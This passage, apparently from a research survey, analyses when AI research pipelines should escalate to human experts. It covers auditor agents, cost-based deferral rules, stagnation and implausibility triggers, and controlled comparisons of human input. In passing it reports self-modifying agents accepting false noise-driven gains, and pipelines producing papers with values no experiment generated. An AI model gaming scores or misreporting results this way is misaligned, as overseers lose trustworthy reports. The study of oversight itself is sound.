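
Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, put a second agent between the one doing the research and the person. Their system carries out computational materials science, and its Auditor agent reviews the work when certain events occur:

- the completion of a major milestone;
- a proposal to change the goal significantly;
- repeated execution failures;
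- contradictory evidence;
- the promotion of a new scientific claim;
- heavy spending on computing;
- an attempt to end the research;
- a request from a person.

The Auditor also recalculates the main results periodically with different software.

In each review, the Auditor checks whether the current goal still follows from the original one, whether the plan serves an open question, whether the runs match the plan, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether speculation is mixed in with the findings. It can then let the work continue, request a missing test, revise the plan, reconsider the goal, reject a claim or return to an earlier state. It escalates to a person when the system cannot justify resolving a conflict by itself.

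This arrangement should cause fewer false alarms than calling an expert at every event, because the Auditor can deal with the routine ones. But a problem reaches the expert only if it matches a listed event and the Auditor escalates it. If the listed events cover 90% of serious problems and the Auditor escalates 90% of those, the expert hears about 81%.

Fei and colleagues tried the system on copper–zinc catalysts, which industry uses to make methanol. They wanted to know whether the molecules that attach to the metal during the reaction draw zinc to the surface or drive it below. The project took several weeks and 13,679 tool calls (individual actions such as running a command or editing a file). People intervened 16 times. Fei and colleagues define seven categories of intervention, two of which did not occur.

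| Category | Count | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the research objective |
| Domain clarification | 0 | |
| Local correction | 3 | Fixed the assignment of jobs to hardware, the rules for stopping processes, and a restart loop |
| Goal steering | 2 | Widened the thesis, and split the work into two papers |
| Method constraint | 1 | Set a limit on physically credible energy shifts |
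| Auditor escalation | 9, including approvals at decision points | Approved plans, computing budgets, standards and final claims |
| Termination decision | 0 | |

Fei and colleagues describe only one of the nine entries in the escalation row as an escalation in the strict sense. In that case, the Auditor found that the system was ranking crystal surfaces with calculations of unequal precision. It blocked the ranking and proposed one standard for all surfaces, which a person adopted. The other eight include choosing the initial proposal, extending the study to zinc-rich alloys and accepting calculations that had levelled off without fully converging. Some of these needed a materials scientist's judgment, but they look more like ordinary project approvals than responses to a warning. One clear escalation is far too few to estimate how often the Auditor asks needlessly or fails to ask when it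 should.

MatHarness also learns to ask less, but more safely than SmartPause. It learns from what a person tells it, while SmartPause also learns from a person's failure to object. After each of the three local corrections and the one method constraint, the team wrote the fix into a reusable instruction, and none of the four problems came back. Fei and colleagues regard these four interventions as needed only once and the other twelve as needed in every run. They may be right, but their evidence comes from only one run.

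The method constraint shows how an expert's answer can become an automated rule. The rule removed eight results that shifted by more than 0.5 electronvolts in either direction, because a shift that large usually meant the simulated surface had rearranged itself, which made the comparison invalid. Yet one of the values behind a final claim about formate, a molecule in the reaction, is −0.65 electronvolts, so the limit apparently has exceptions that somebody still has to judge.

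In a small test of the Auditor, MatHarness correctly judged all eight cases, four sound and four with planted flaws. A language model without tools caught two of the flaws and passed none of the sound cases. This is encouraging evidence that the system can find errors, but the test did not measure whether the Auditor escalates the right ones.

### How the rules compare with those of CoDaS

| System | Signal | Who judges it | What the person has to do | Test of the trigger |
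|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | Surprising strength without precedent, conflict with the literature, or no gain over a baseline | Not specified, probably a language model using computed scores | Interpret the result, or suggest a new feature | None |
| Deep Research | Seven conditions, plus a limit of 5 cycles | A language model, and a counter for the limit | Approve or change the hypothesis, data and next tasks | None |
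| AutoResearchClaw (SmartPause) | Estimated uncertainty, adjusted for past approvals | A numerical threshold, though models may supply the scores | Approve, reject, edit or guide the stage's output | Only alongside six fixed pauses, with scripted responses |
| MatHarness | Eight events, then five checks of consistency | A language model, with some programmed checks | Resolve the conflict, or approve a decision | Flaw detection on eight cases, but not escalation |

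Contradiction is the CoDaS condition that recurs most clearly in the other systems. Deep Research pauses when it finds one, and MatHarness calls the Auditor. But CoDaS compares a finding with established findings in the field, whereas the other two mainly look for conflicts within the evidence they have collected. In the catalyst study, a fast approximate method suggested that most molecules made little difference to the zinc. Slower, more accurate calculations then showed that they drove it below the surface in 14 of 17 cases. A person confirmed that the fast method should be used only to choose which calculations to run first. The system could detect that conflict without using the literature. Deep Research would also detect a conflict between its data and a published finding, but only if its search had retrieved the right paper.

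Other systems have only partial equivalents of the stagnation trigger. Deep Research's convergence condition requires a well-supported hypothesis, so a search that has found nothing may continue until it reaches the five-cycle limit. MatHarness reacts to repeated execution failures, but a calculation can run without errors and still produce nothing useful. In AutoResearchClaw's custom mode, the user can set how many times a stage retries before it pauses, with a published default of two. None of the three compares successive rounds with a performance baseline, as CoDaS is supposed to.

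These trigger rules don't include the plausibility gap. Fei and colleagues want people to validate unexpected physical anomalies, but they give no rule for recognising one, and none of the nine approvals concerns a result that was too good. AutoResearchClaw predicts the quality of the final paper partly from how far the results improve on the baselines, so leakage would raise the prediction. The guide doesn't specify whether SmartPause uses the same estimate, but if it does, a suspiciously good result may make a pause less likely.

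General-purpose systems may lack this trigger because it depends on knowing what a normal result looks like, which differs between datasets. A domain expert could supply an expected range for each outcome before the run starts, and a simple program could then check for results outside that range.

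## Theory: when asking is worth its cost, and when a system should withdraw a conclusion

An expected range would show that a result is unusual, but an unusual result isn't always worth an expert's time. Whether to ask the expert depends on how likely the result is to be wrong, how serious the mistake would be, and how good the expert is at spotting it. Researchers in pattern recognition worked out a simple version of this calculation more than fifty years ago.

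### The reject option and learning to defer

A program that reads handwritten digits can either name a digit or leave the case to a person, which researchers call the reject option. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for using it. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and leaving the case to a person carries a penalty of 0.2. If the program's best guess has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty for answering is 0.3, so the program should leave the case to the person. If the chance is 90%, the average penalty is only 0.1, so the program should answer. The break-even point is 80%, or 1 minus the penalty for rejection.

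The program doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But errors that move a case across the threshold matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories.

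Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every rejected case, as if the person were equally good at all of them. Learning to defer drops that assumption by training the program together with a rule for handing cases over, using examples that show where the expert does well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested this on images in 100 categories, with simulated experts who were right 94% of the time in some categories and guessed in the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, their method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than deferring whenever the program's confidence was low.

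They also found that an earlier training method taught the program never to defer to the expert. The program's errors on its training examples fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the program always looked like the better choice. A research pipeline could make the same mistake if it judged its reliability on data it had already been fitted to.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that learns which expert to ask and what information to give them, and counts a fee for each. CoDaS decides in advance what information to give its expert by hiding all performance measures. Learning-to-defer methods need many past cases with known answers, which a pipeline working on a new question won't have, so it needs a rule with explicit costs.

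### A cost rule for research results

Suppose a pipeline is about to claim a result that may be true or may be an artefact of leakage, chance or error. The values in this table, and all numbers calculated from them, are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the result is an artefact | Varies |
| h | Chance that the expert catches an artefact | 0.8 |
| L | Loss if an artefact goes uncaught | 100 hours |
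| f | Chance that the expert wrongly rejects a true result | 0.1 |
| G | Value of a true result | 200 hours |
| c | Cost of asking | 2 hours |

If the pipeline claims the result without asking, its expected loss is p·L. If it asks and follows the answer, it still loses p·(1 − h)·L from artefacts that the expert misses. It also loses (1 − p)·f·G from true results that the expert rejects, and it pays c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

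p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·G > c

The break-even value of p is (c + f·G) / (h·L + f·G), which here is (2 + 20) / (80 + 20), or 0.22. On average, asking saves 28 hours when p = 0.5 and loses 12 hours when p = 0.1.

The expert's time accounts for very little of that threshold. If the expert worked for free, the threshold would fall only to 0.20. If the expert took two hours but never rejected a true result, it would fall to about 0.03. So a designer who wants the system to ask more often may gain more from reducing wrongful rejections than from making the questions quicker to answer.

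The rule assumes that the pipeline always obeys the expert, which isn't always sensible. Suppose p is 0.1. The probability that the result is an artefact and the expert rejects it is 0.08, and the probability that it is true and the expert rejects it is 0.09. A rejected result is therefore still slightly more likely to be true than not. Since keeping a true result gains twice as much as keeping an artefact loses, the pipeline should keep it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected outcome of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action without it. If every answer leads to the same action, this value is zero and the two hours are wasted.

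A result can also be too doubtful to ask about. Once p passes two thirds, dropping the result has a lower expected loss than claiming it, so asking must be compared with dropping. With these numbers, asking is better only up to p = 0.89. The pipeline should claim the result when p is below 0.22, ask between 0.22 and 0.89, and let an automated gate reject it above 0.89. Chow's rule for two categories and Horvitz's scheduling program LookOut also involve a person only in a middle range of probabilities.

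Dong and colleagues tested their version on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. Its advantage over a confidence threshold is that it takes the stakes into account. In their tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal. But the language model has to estimate the probabilities itself.

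*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates when a simulated robot that has dropped or failed to find an object should ask a person what went wrong. A wrong repair carries ten times the penalty of a retry, and a question carries three times. A script plays the person, giving the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% and a wrong cause 5%. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 82% if a question carries the same penalty as one retry. If the penalty equals ten retries, the robot should never ask.

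The six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't behave like this. The models asked about as often when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence barely predicted whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy instead. In a research pipeline, that means estimating p without relying on the model's confidence in its own result.

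### When the expert is sceptical

The conflicting-evidence trigger makes the system ask about results that contradict what the expert was taught. An expert who trusts the textbook will probably reject more of these results, including more of the true ones. If f rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the break-even point rises from 0.22 to 0.57.

Suppose 100 contradictory results trigger a question to the expert, and 40 are artefacts and 60 are true. If the expert wrongly rejects a tenth of the true results (f = 0.1), 6 discoveries are lost, and asking still saves an average of 18 hours per result. If a more sceptical expert rejects half of them (f = 0.5), 30 are lost, and asking about the same results loses an average of 30 hours per result. True results that overturn an established finding may also be worth more than ordinary ones. If the value of a true result, G, is 1,000 hours,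 asking the sceptical expert breaks even only when the probability of an artefact is 0.87.

At the extreme, an expert might reject every finding that contradicts the textbook. This expert would catch every artefact, but asking would be worthless because the answer is predictable. The low agreement among CoDaS's reviewers suggests that h and f could differ considerably between experts.

A sceptic does less harm if a rejection leads to a repeat of the experiment instead of being final. Suppose a repeat takes 20 hours and always gives the right answer. With f still at 0.5, asking is then better than claiming the result immediately when p is above 0.16, a lower threshold than for the more balanced expert with a veto. But when p is above 0.31, repeating the experiment without asking anyone is better still. For contradictions, an independent test may often be a better use of resources than an opinion.

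### Why a very good result deserves suspicion

Base rates give a first estimate of p. Suppose, again for illustration, that a pipeline screens 1,000 candidate markers and sets a high performance threshold.

| Kind of candidate | Number | Share that passes the bar | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real marker | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Leaks information about the answer | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Null (unrelated to the disease) | 960 | 1% | 9.6 |

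About 46 candidates pass, but only 9 of them, or a fifth, are real. The bar stops 99% of the null candidates, but the share is still low because real markers are rare and leaking markers perform as well as real ones.

For a candidate that passes, p is therefore about 0.8, which is in the range where asking is worthwhile. With the earlier time estimates, asking saves about 58 hours compared with claiming the result and 17 compared with dropping it. Reviewing all 46 takes about 90 hours of the expert's time and leaves about 8 real markers and 7 artefacts, so just over half of the surviving claims are true.

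That calculation treats the expert as equally good at catching leaks and flukes, which is doubtful. A kidney specialist may recognise molecule M as a drug breakdown product, but would have nothing to recognise in a chance association. Testing on new patients is a better way to catch flukes.

Even if a higher bar removes every null candidate, 27 leaks and 9 real markers remain, so three quarters of the results are still wrong. A much higher bar could increase that share, because real biological associations are often weak, as with CoDaS's best sign of depression, while a leak can produce a nearly perfect score. Suppose that only 1 of the 10 real markers passes the higher bar but 18 of the 30 leaks do. Then p is about 0.95, and the cost rule favours automatic rejection, which is how CoDaS handles implausibly strong correlations. The one real marker would be rejected too.

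A near-perfect score can be genuine or misleading, and Pathak and Krishna give an example of each. One program used camera images to identify why a robot had failed to place an object, and its accuracy was 99.8%. One of the causes involved moving the container, and the program had learned where the container appeared in the picture. Its accuracy fell to 60.5% when the camera angle changed. Another program used force sensors to identify why a robot had dropped an object. It scored 98.6% and passed every check. The scores alone would not have shown which result was genuine. A pipeline could run such checks first and send the expert only the results that pass.

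*Infinity Machine* (2026) sets a numerical threshold for this kind of suspicion. The system improves its own prompts and procedures and scores each change on two sets of tasks. It tolerates drops of up to 0.03 as noise and holds any gain larger than 0.3 for human review. The review rule applies to changes in the system itself, not to scientific findings, but a similar rule would give CoDaS's plausibility gap the threshold it lacks.

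### How many failed rounds justify a question

When a search stalls, there is no result to check, so the pipeline has to decide instead whether to try another round or ask an expert for an idea. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a closely related choice, where an agent is missing some information, such as a specification for a purchase, and can search old records for it or ask a person.

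Let r be the chance that the search can succeed at all, and a the chance that one round succeeds if it can. After k failed rounds, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = r·a·(1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − r + r·(1 − a)ᵏ)

Each failed search makes it more likely that there is nothing to find, so q falls. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy for an agent with no other work is to search until a certain number of rounds have failed, then ask. In their example, r is 0.6, a is 0.5, and the person is available half the time. A round of delay costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person's answer costs 1. With these values, the best number of failures to allow before asking depends on the cost of interrupting the person.

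| Fee for interrupting | Failed rounds before asking | Chance that the next round succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 3 | 8% |
| 60 | 6 | 1% |

The agent may also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. Likewise, a pipeline whose search has stalled could ask for a new feature and validate its existing candidates in the meantime. However, the model assumes that the person's answer is always correct, whereas a clinician who suggests a new feature is only making an informed guess.

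It also assumes that the agent knows when a search has succeeded, but research scores are noisy. An accuracy of about 70% measured on 40 questions has a standard error of about seven points, so a useless change can easily look like progress. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested AI agents that rewrote their own instructions and kept every change that raised their score on 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the agents still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these were false gains. Such noise can keep a stagnation trigger from firing, because a lucky score makes the search appear to be progressing. If a useless round has a 10% chance of beating the baseline by luck, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five such rounds will do so.

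One remedy is to require a margin of improvement. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed this in *The Ladder* for machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly test against the same hidden data. The leaderboard changes only when an entry beats the previous best by more than a set amount. The team of research agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) uses a more flexible rule. The team accepts a gain larger than twice the normal variation between runs and repeats the experiment if the gain is smaller. ZayxShawn's method works like a series of bets on the questions where the old and new versions differ. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the new version is right, and shrinks by half when it is wrong. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

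Stricter rules for accepting changes also reject some real improvements. In a worked case with two test episodes, *ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates that a guard against noise cuts the chance of accepting a useless change from 17% to 1%, but also cuts the chance of accepting a useful one from 65% to 25%. A pipeline with such a guard would often conclude wrongly that it had stalled, and would call the expert needlessly.

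A system should wait through more failed rounds when its score is noisier. With the values of r and a above and a score that recognises every real gain, three failed rounds reduce the chance that there is anything left to find from 60% to 16%. If the score recognises only two in five real gains, it takes ten failed rounds to get that low, and CoDaS's depression search lasted only four rounds.

A fixed count therefore can't suit every dataset. *ExpEvolve* (2026) still uses one, treating a search as stuck when its best score has barely changed for a few generations. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, argue that such a count is hard to choose because it ignores the data. They stop tuning a machine-learning model once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of the score estimate. Xie, Cai and colleagues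 (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, also account for the cost of each further trial. These rules determine when to end a search, but a pipeline could also use them to decide when to ask an expert about it.

Waiting too long can waste computation. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) presents a way to detect when a system stops improving. On three benchmarks, it saved 48% to 92% of the tokens (the units of text a language model processes) with no clear loss of accuracy.

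A long run of failures may also be due more to the searcher than to the problem. AutoScientists and a single-agent system started from the same program. AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one only recalibrated the starting point. The single-agent system found none in 100 and never proposed the change that gave AutoScientists its first gain. In the formula, the value of a was close to zero for that agent, so no number of further rounds would have helped much. When progress stalls, AutoScientists reopens a discussion among its agents without involving a person.

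A system may also be stuck because of its own history. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) shows that including earlier attempts in a language model's prompt can make a good solution less likely. In tests with a small model, two methods that did this performed worse than the model without the history. Restarting without the earlier attempts is cheaper than consulting a clinician, so it makes sense to try that first.

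### CARTOGRAPH: select, resolve, refuse

A pipeline may also need to withdraw a conclusion. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) presents CARTOGRAPH, a checking layer for AI research systems that has an explicit rule for this. CARTOGRAPH tries to identify the right model in a fixed library of scientific models.

Their main example is pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs, distributes and removes drugs. The library has three models of a drug taken by mouth. One treats the body as a single compartment, another adds a delay before absorption, and the third uses two compartments. Each round has up to three steps:

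1. **Select.** CARTOGRAPH keeps a matrix of how strongly past experiments distinguish between the models. Directions in which the matrix carries little or no information, below a threshold τ, are unresolved. The system chooses the experiment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty in those directions.
2. **Resolve.** If no unresolved directions remain, the loop ends.
3. **Refuse.** After each experiment, the system fits every model to all the data so far and checks whether even the best one fits badly. If so, it flags the library as inadequate and revokes any model it has named.

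The system can determine which of the three models is best even when all three are wrong, so resolving a question is separate from refusing to answer it.

The refusal step uses the residual ρ, the misfit of the best model divided by the size of measured features such as the drug's peak concentration. If ρ is above a limit δ, the system refuses. Otherwise it checks the gap μ between the two best models' scores on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rates a model on its fit, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. If μ is large enough, the system tentatively names the best model. If not, it stays undecided.

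Shah and Kartik calibrate the thresholds on initial data and keep them fixed. For δ, they repeatedly resample the residuals that arise when a model in the library is correct and take the 95th percentile, which gives values from 0.20 to 0.25. The minimum for μ is 2.0, which counts as positive evidence for the better model on a standard scale. They set τ at one thousandth of the largest value in the matrix's spectrum.

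Setting δ this way limits false alarms to about 5% per check, though over five rounds the chance of at least one could be as high as 25%. It does not limit misses, which depend on how different the true mechanism looks from the models in the library. Nobody knows this difference in advance.

Shah and Kartik tested refusal by simulating three drugs whose behaviour none of the models could represent, plus a control that one model could.

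| True mechanism | ρ | μ | Accepts a library model at δ = 0.25 | At δ = 0.30 | At δ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate changes over time | 0.340 | 0.563 | No | No | Yes |
| Removal reaches a maximum rate | 0.260 | 0.774 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drug returns from the bile to the gut | 0.325 | 0.606 | No | No | Yes |
| Control, within the library | 0.134 | 1.300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all three outside cases, CARTOGRAPH identified one of its own models in the starting round or the next, then withdrew that identification in later rounds as more data raised ρ above 0.25. A pipeline that stopped at the first good fit would have reported the wrong mechanism in all three. The control kept its identification throughout.

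However, the second drug exceeded the limit by only 0.01, and four simulated cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The control's μ of 1.3 is also below the stated minimum of 2.0, so by the published rule the system should have stayed undecided, and Shah and Kartik don't explain why it didn't. They also audited past claims from A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory, but only the drug test shows a system changing its conclusion during a run.

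An uncertainty measure failed on the same cases. Shah and Kartik calculated how much the best model's predictions varied, and the variation stayed below the refusal limit for all three outside drugs. Predictions can vary little even when the model is wrong, which is another reason to doubt uncertainty triggers such as SmartPause.

The residual also has a blind spot, because a leak makes a model fit too well. ρ would therefore be low for molecule M, and CARTOGRAPH's refusal rule would not trigger. The rule suits data that contradict every available explanation, so it is closer to CoDaS's conflicting-evidence trigger than to the plausibility gap.

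Shah and Kartik call refusal a "stop and escalate" signal, but their algorithm flags the problem and continues to the next experiment without waiting for a person. It still chooses that experiment for its power to separate models that may all be wrong. A designer would have to make the flag prompt a question to an expert, and the experiments could continue while the expert considers it, as Wang and colleagues' model allows. For all three outside drugs, most of the misfit was in the peak concentration, so the system could ask a pharmacologist what process would change the peak in a way that none of its models can reproduce. The answer might be a fourth model for the library.

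## Controlled experiments: how much human input helps, and at which steps

The cost rule depends on how much an expert's answer improves the outcome, and the worked examples used only illustrative values for this. Measuring the improvement requires running one pipeline on the same questions with different amounts of human input. Four experiments come close to this, but only one had real people intervene, and none isolated the effect of a trigger for calling a domain expert.

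### Seven modes on ten topics

The experiment with the widest range of human input used AutoResearchClaw. Liu and colleagues gave the pipeline ten machine-learning topics, such as how to handle rare categories in data. They ran each topic once in each of seven modes, from no human input to input at all 23 stages. Finished papers got a score from 1 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark.

Thirteen of the 70 runs were invalid. Eleven failed at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper if the experiments have produced no usable numbers. The last column of the table shows the published acceptance rates converted into counts over all ten topics.

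| Mode | Where the input comes | Valid runs | Mean score | Accepted, share of valid runs | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| CoPilot | The same three, plus hypotheses, result analysis and paper draft | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
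| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, paper draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full autonomy or approval at every stage. On topics where both modes being compared finished, papers from CoPilot, the mode with targeted interventions, scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step's and 3.21 higher than Full-Auto's. But the published acceptance rates overstate CoPilot's performance because they exclude the two topics on which it produced nothing valid. If invalid runs count as zero, CoPilot's average score falls to 5.8, while Step-by-Step's stays at 5.19 because it had no invalid runs.

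A lead of seven accepted papers to five could easily be luck. If the two modes were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about two-thirds of the time. The gap between seven and two is harder to attribute to luck, which would produce one that large only about 7% of the time.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much the runs vary. Post-Experiment runs work exactly like Full-Auto runs until the results are in, when they first get input. Yet eight Full-Auto runs were valid and only six Post-Experiment runs were. A lack of usable numbers usually results from problems in earlier stages, though the late input may have caused a failure or two. So chance can probably shift a mode's count by two, and CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step is also two.

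The paper is unclear about how much human input each mode received. Its table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while its text gives 19 and 29. The extra interventions might come from repeated stages or from SmartPause, the uncertainty trigger that CoPilot adds to its fixed pauses. If SmartPause produced most of CoPilot's extra 13, the best mode relied on the trigger far more than the table suggests. No mode used SmartPause alone, so the experiment mainly compares checkpoints that the designers chose in advance.

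Rerunning the pipeline without human input also raises the score. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran each topic three times in Full-Auto mode and kept the best-scoring paper. All ten topics then yielded a paper, and the average rose to 5.62, higher than the averages for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step with one attempt. Only three of the ten papers passed, so those three must have averaged at least 7. A run costs $3 to $15 in model fees, so three runs may well cost less than half an hour of a specialist's time. A fair test would compare reruns with human input at equal cost, but nobody has done one.

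Rerunning the system and keeping the best paper can favor a run with leakage. If the answer leaks in one run out of three, that run's results will probably look the strongest, so its paper may well be the one kept.

### Input before and after the experiment

Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each contain half of CoPilot's pauses, and according to Liu and colleagues they fix different problems. Input before the experiment makes the design feasible. On one topic, it cut a plan from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which the system could finish, and specified suitable statistical tests. Input after the experiment makes the paper's claims match its measurements, but can't supply evidence that the experiment didn't produce.

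Each half alone helped little, with three papers accepted, compared with two for no input and seven for CoPilot. Gate-Only also has three pauses, but it places two before the experiment and one after, and it had five papers accepted. This suggests that input both before and after the experiment matters more than the number of pauses. With ten topics per mode, this pattern is plausible but tentative.

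The pattern matters for triggers because a plausibility gap or a contradiction can appear only once there is a result. CoDaS's triggers for those conditions would therefore call the expert at about the point where Post-Experiment input begins, after a poor design has already used up the computing budget. The expert's answer helps most if the pipeline can go back and repeat the experiment. AutoResearchClaw can, because it decides whether to do so one stage after analyzing the results. A pipeline probably needs both an early checkpoint for the design and a late trigger for the result.

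### Eight methods with identical results

Early input seems to have helped in T10, the topic that Liu and colleagues examine most closely. T10 compares methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data for testing. These estimates tend to be inaccurate with small samples, some methods more so than others. T10's Full-Auto run is the one in which all eight methods showed an error of exactly zero and the warning that followed reached nobody.

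Anyone who works with small samples would have doubted those zeros immediately. Besides the warning, AutoResearchClaw has two automated defences against such results. One check looks for conditions with identical code before an experiment. A small pilot run is also supposed to detect when every condition scores the same, and adjust the difficulty of the task. Neither prevented the problem here. The registry of measured numbers then passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements, and it cannot check whether a measurement is relevant to the research question.

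The paper scored 4.0 on the final quality check, below the pass mark, so the run was wasted but did not lead to a false discovery. A rule that stopped the run at the existing warning would have prevented this waste without an expert's help.

In CoPilot mode, the system received instructions to verify that the methods gave different results, check that the slowest method would fit the time limit, and claim nothing that was missing from the logs. This run compared nine procedures, found differences between them and scored 8.0. But the system's internal debate also changed. Its agents questioned whether the design could detect a difference in the CoPilot run, but not in the Full-Auto run. With one run of each, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the instructions and how much from a better debate.

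### Who gave the input, and who scored the papers

A script, not a live person, supplied all the expert input, and each mode received the same content at the stages it covered. Liu and colleagues don't say who wrote the script or when. The T10 instructions address exactly the fault that ruined the Full-Auto run. If the script's writers had already seen that run fail, they knew something a real expert would not have known.

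The script also makes Step-by-Step's low score hard to explain. That mode covers all six of CoPilot's stages, so it should have received the same guidance there, plus approvals at the other 17. Luck or SmartPause seems at least as likely a cause as the one Liu and colleagues suggest, which is that the extra approvals added noise. A script doesn't get tired, and it isn't obvious why approving a sound stage should lower a paper's score by two points.

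The approvals also involved little reviewing. Liu and colleagues audited 20 papers from the Full-Auto and Step-by-Step modes and found that 16 of them included the same figure twice. With only ten topics, at most ten of those papers could be from Full-Auto runs, so at least six came from Step-by-Step runs, in which the script had approved every stage. A person reading the drafts would presumably have noticed the repeated figures. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about what happens when a real expert has to approve everything.

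A program probably scored the papers too. Liu and colleagues mention no human graders for the ten-topic comparison, and in the T10 case the scores come from the pipeline's own final quality check, which is also one of the stages where CoPilot receives input. There is also reason to distrust the pass mark. When they removed the registry of measured numbers in another test, accepted papers rose from three to five, but a manual check found that three of the five contained values no experiment had produced.

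Automated reviewers can score papers very differently from human reviewers. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pipeline for machine-learning research, built on models that are now well out of date. Ten doctoral students reviewed 15 papers that the system had written unaided and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 10, while automated reviewers gave the system's papers 6.1. With a pass mark of 5, the choice of reviewer would determine whether the average paper passed.

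That experiment is also the one in which people intervened while the system was running. In co-pilot mode, a researcher read the output of each stage and either let the system continue or gave it notes and made it repeat the stage. Outside reviewers gave the resulting papers 4.38, compared with 3.8 for papers the same main model wrote alone. Technical quality and soundness improved most, while significance and contribution to the field hardly changed.

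The researchers who guided the agents rated the experiments in their papers at only 2.38 out of 5, while other reviewers had given the unaided experiments 3.2. *Agent Laboratory* reports that the researchers found it difficult to get the agents to do exactly what they had in mind. Each researcher guided one paper on a topic they chose and one on a set topic. Within each group of papers, the average ratings are all multiples of 0.25, so there were probably only four researchers and eight papers. The half-point gain is weak evidence because it comes from so few papers, although it agrees with AutoResearchClaw's result that some input is better than none.

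In another comparison by Liu and colleagues, with more careful scoring, human input helped much less. Two AI reviewers graded the code, experiments and analysis on 25 topics against detailed criteria, and human experts graded a subset. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto, which runs unattended, scored 0.596. That gap was smaller than Full-Auto's lead over the next best system, AIDE-ML, which scored 0.511. About four fifths of the gain from human input came from the analysis of results, where the score rose from 0.442 to 0.523. Input hardly changed how well the code ran. If that holds more generally, a person's time is better spent interpreting results than working on how the system produces them.

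### A stored model of one researcher's judgment

Since experts are expensive, a designer might store one expert's judgment for the pipeline to consult. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tested this on a pipeline that looks for better ways to train a simulated four-legged robot to reach a goal through a field of obstacles. The robot trains at one obstacle density and is scored on its success rate across six, with extra weight on the crowded ones.

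The intervener is a program called kkanbu that holds 54 linked statements about what makes research worthwhile, most of them from interviews with one researcher. One statement is that a score without an explanation of what caused it isn't a real result. When an agent asks a question, kkanbu retrieves the relevant statements, and a language model writes an answer in the researcher's voice. The agents consult kkanbu at four fixed points: when choosing what to search for in the literature, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results, and which open question to take up next.

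Zhang and colleagues ran the pipeline on eleven lines of research, once with kkanbu and once without. Before each experiment, both versions had to record what they predicted and what outcome would count as failure, and they could not change the record later.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Failed predictions among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
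| Best score from training | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Best score with adjustments after training | 92.4 | None tried |

The stored judgment did not clearly improve the scores. The score of 92.4 comes from adding a filter that limits the robot's speed when it is about to hit something. The filter added 4.9 points without further training, but the researchers tried five settings on the test itself and chose the best, so the score is somewhat optimistic.

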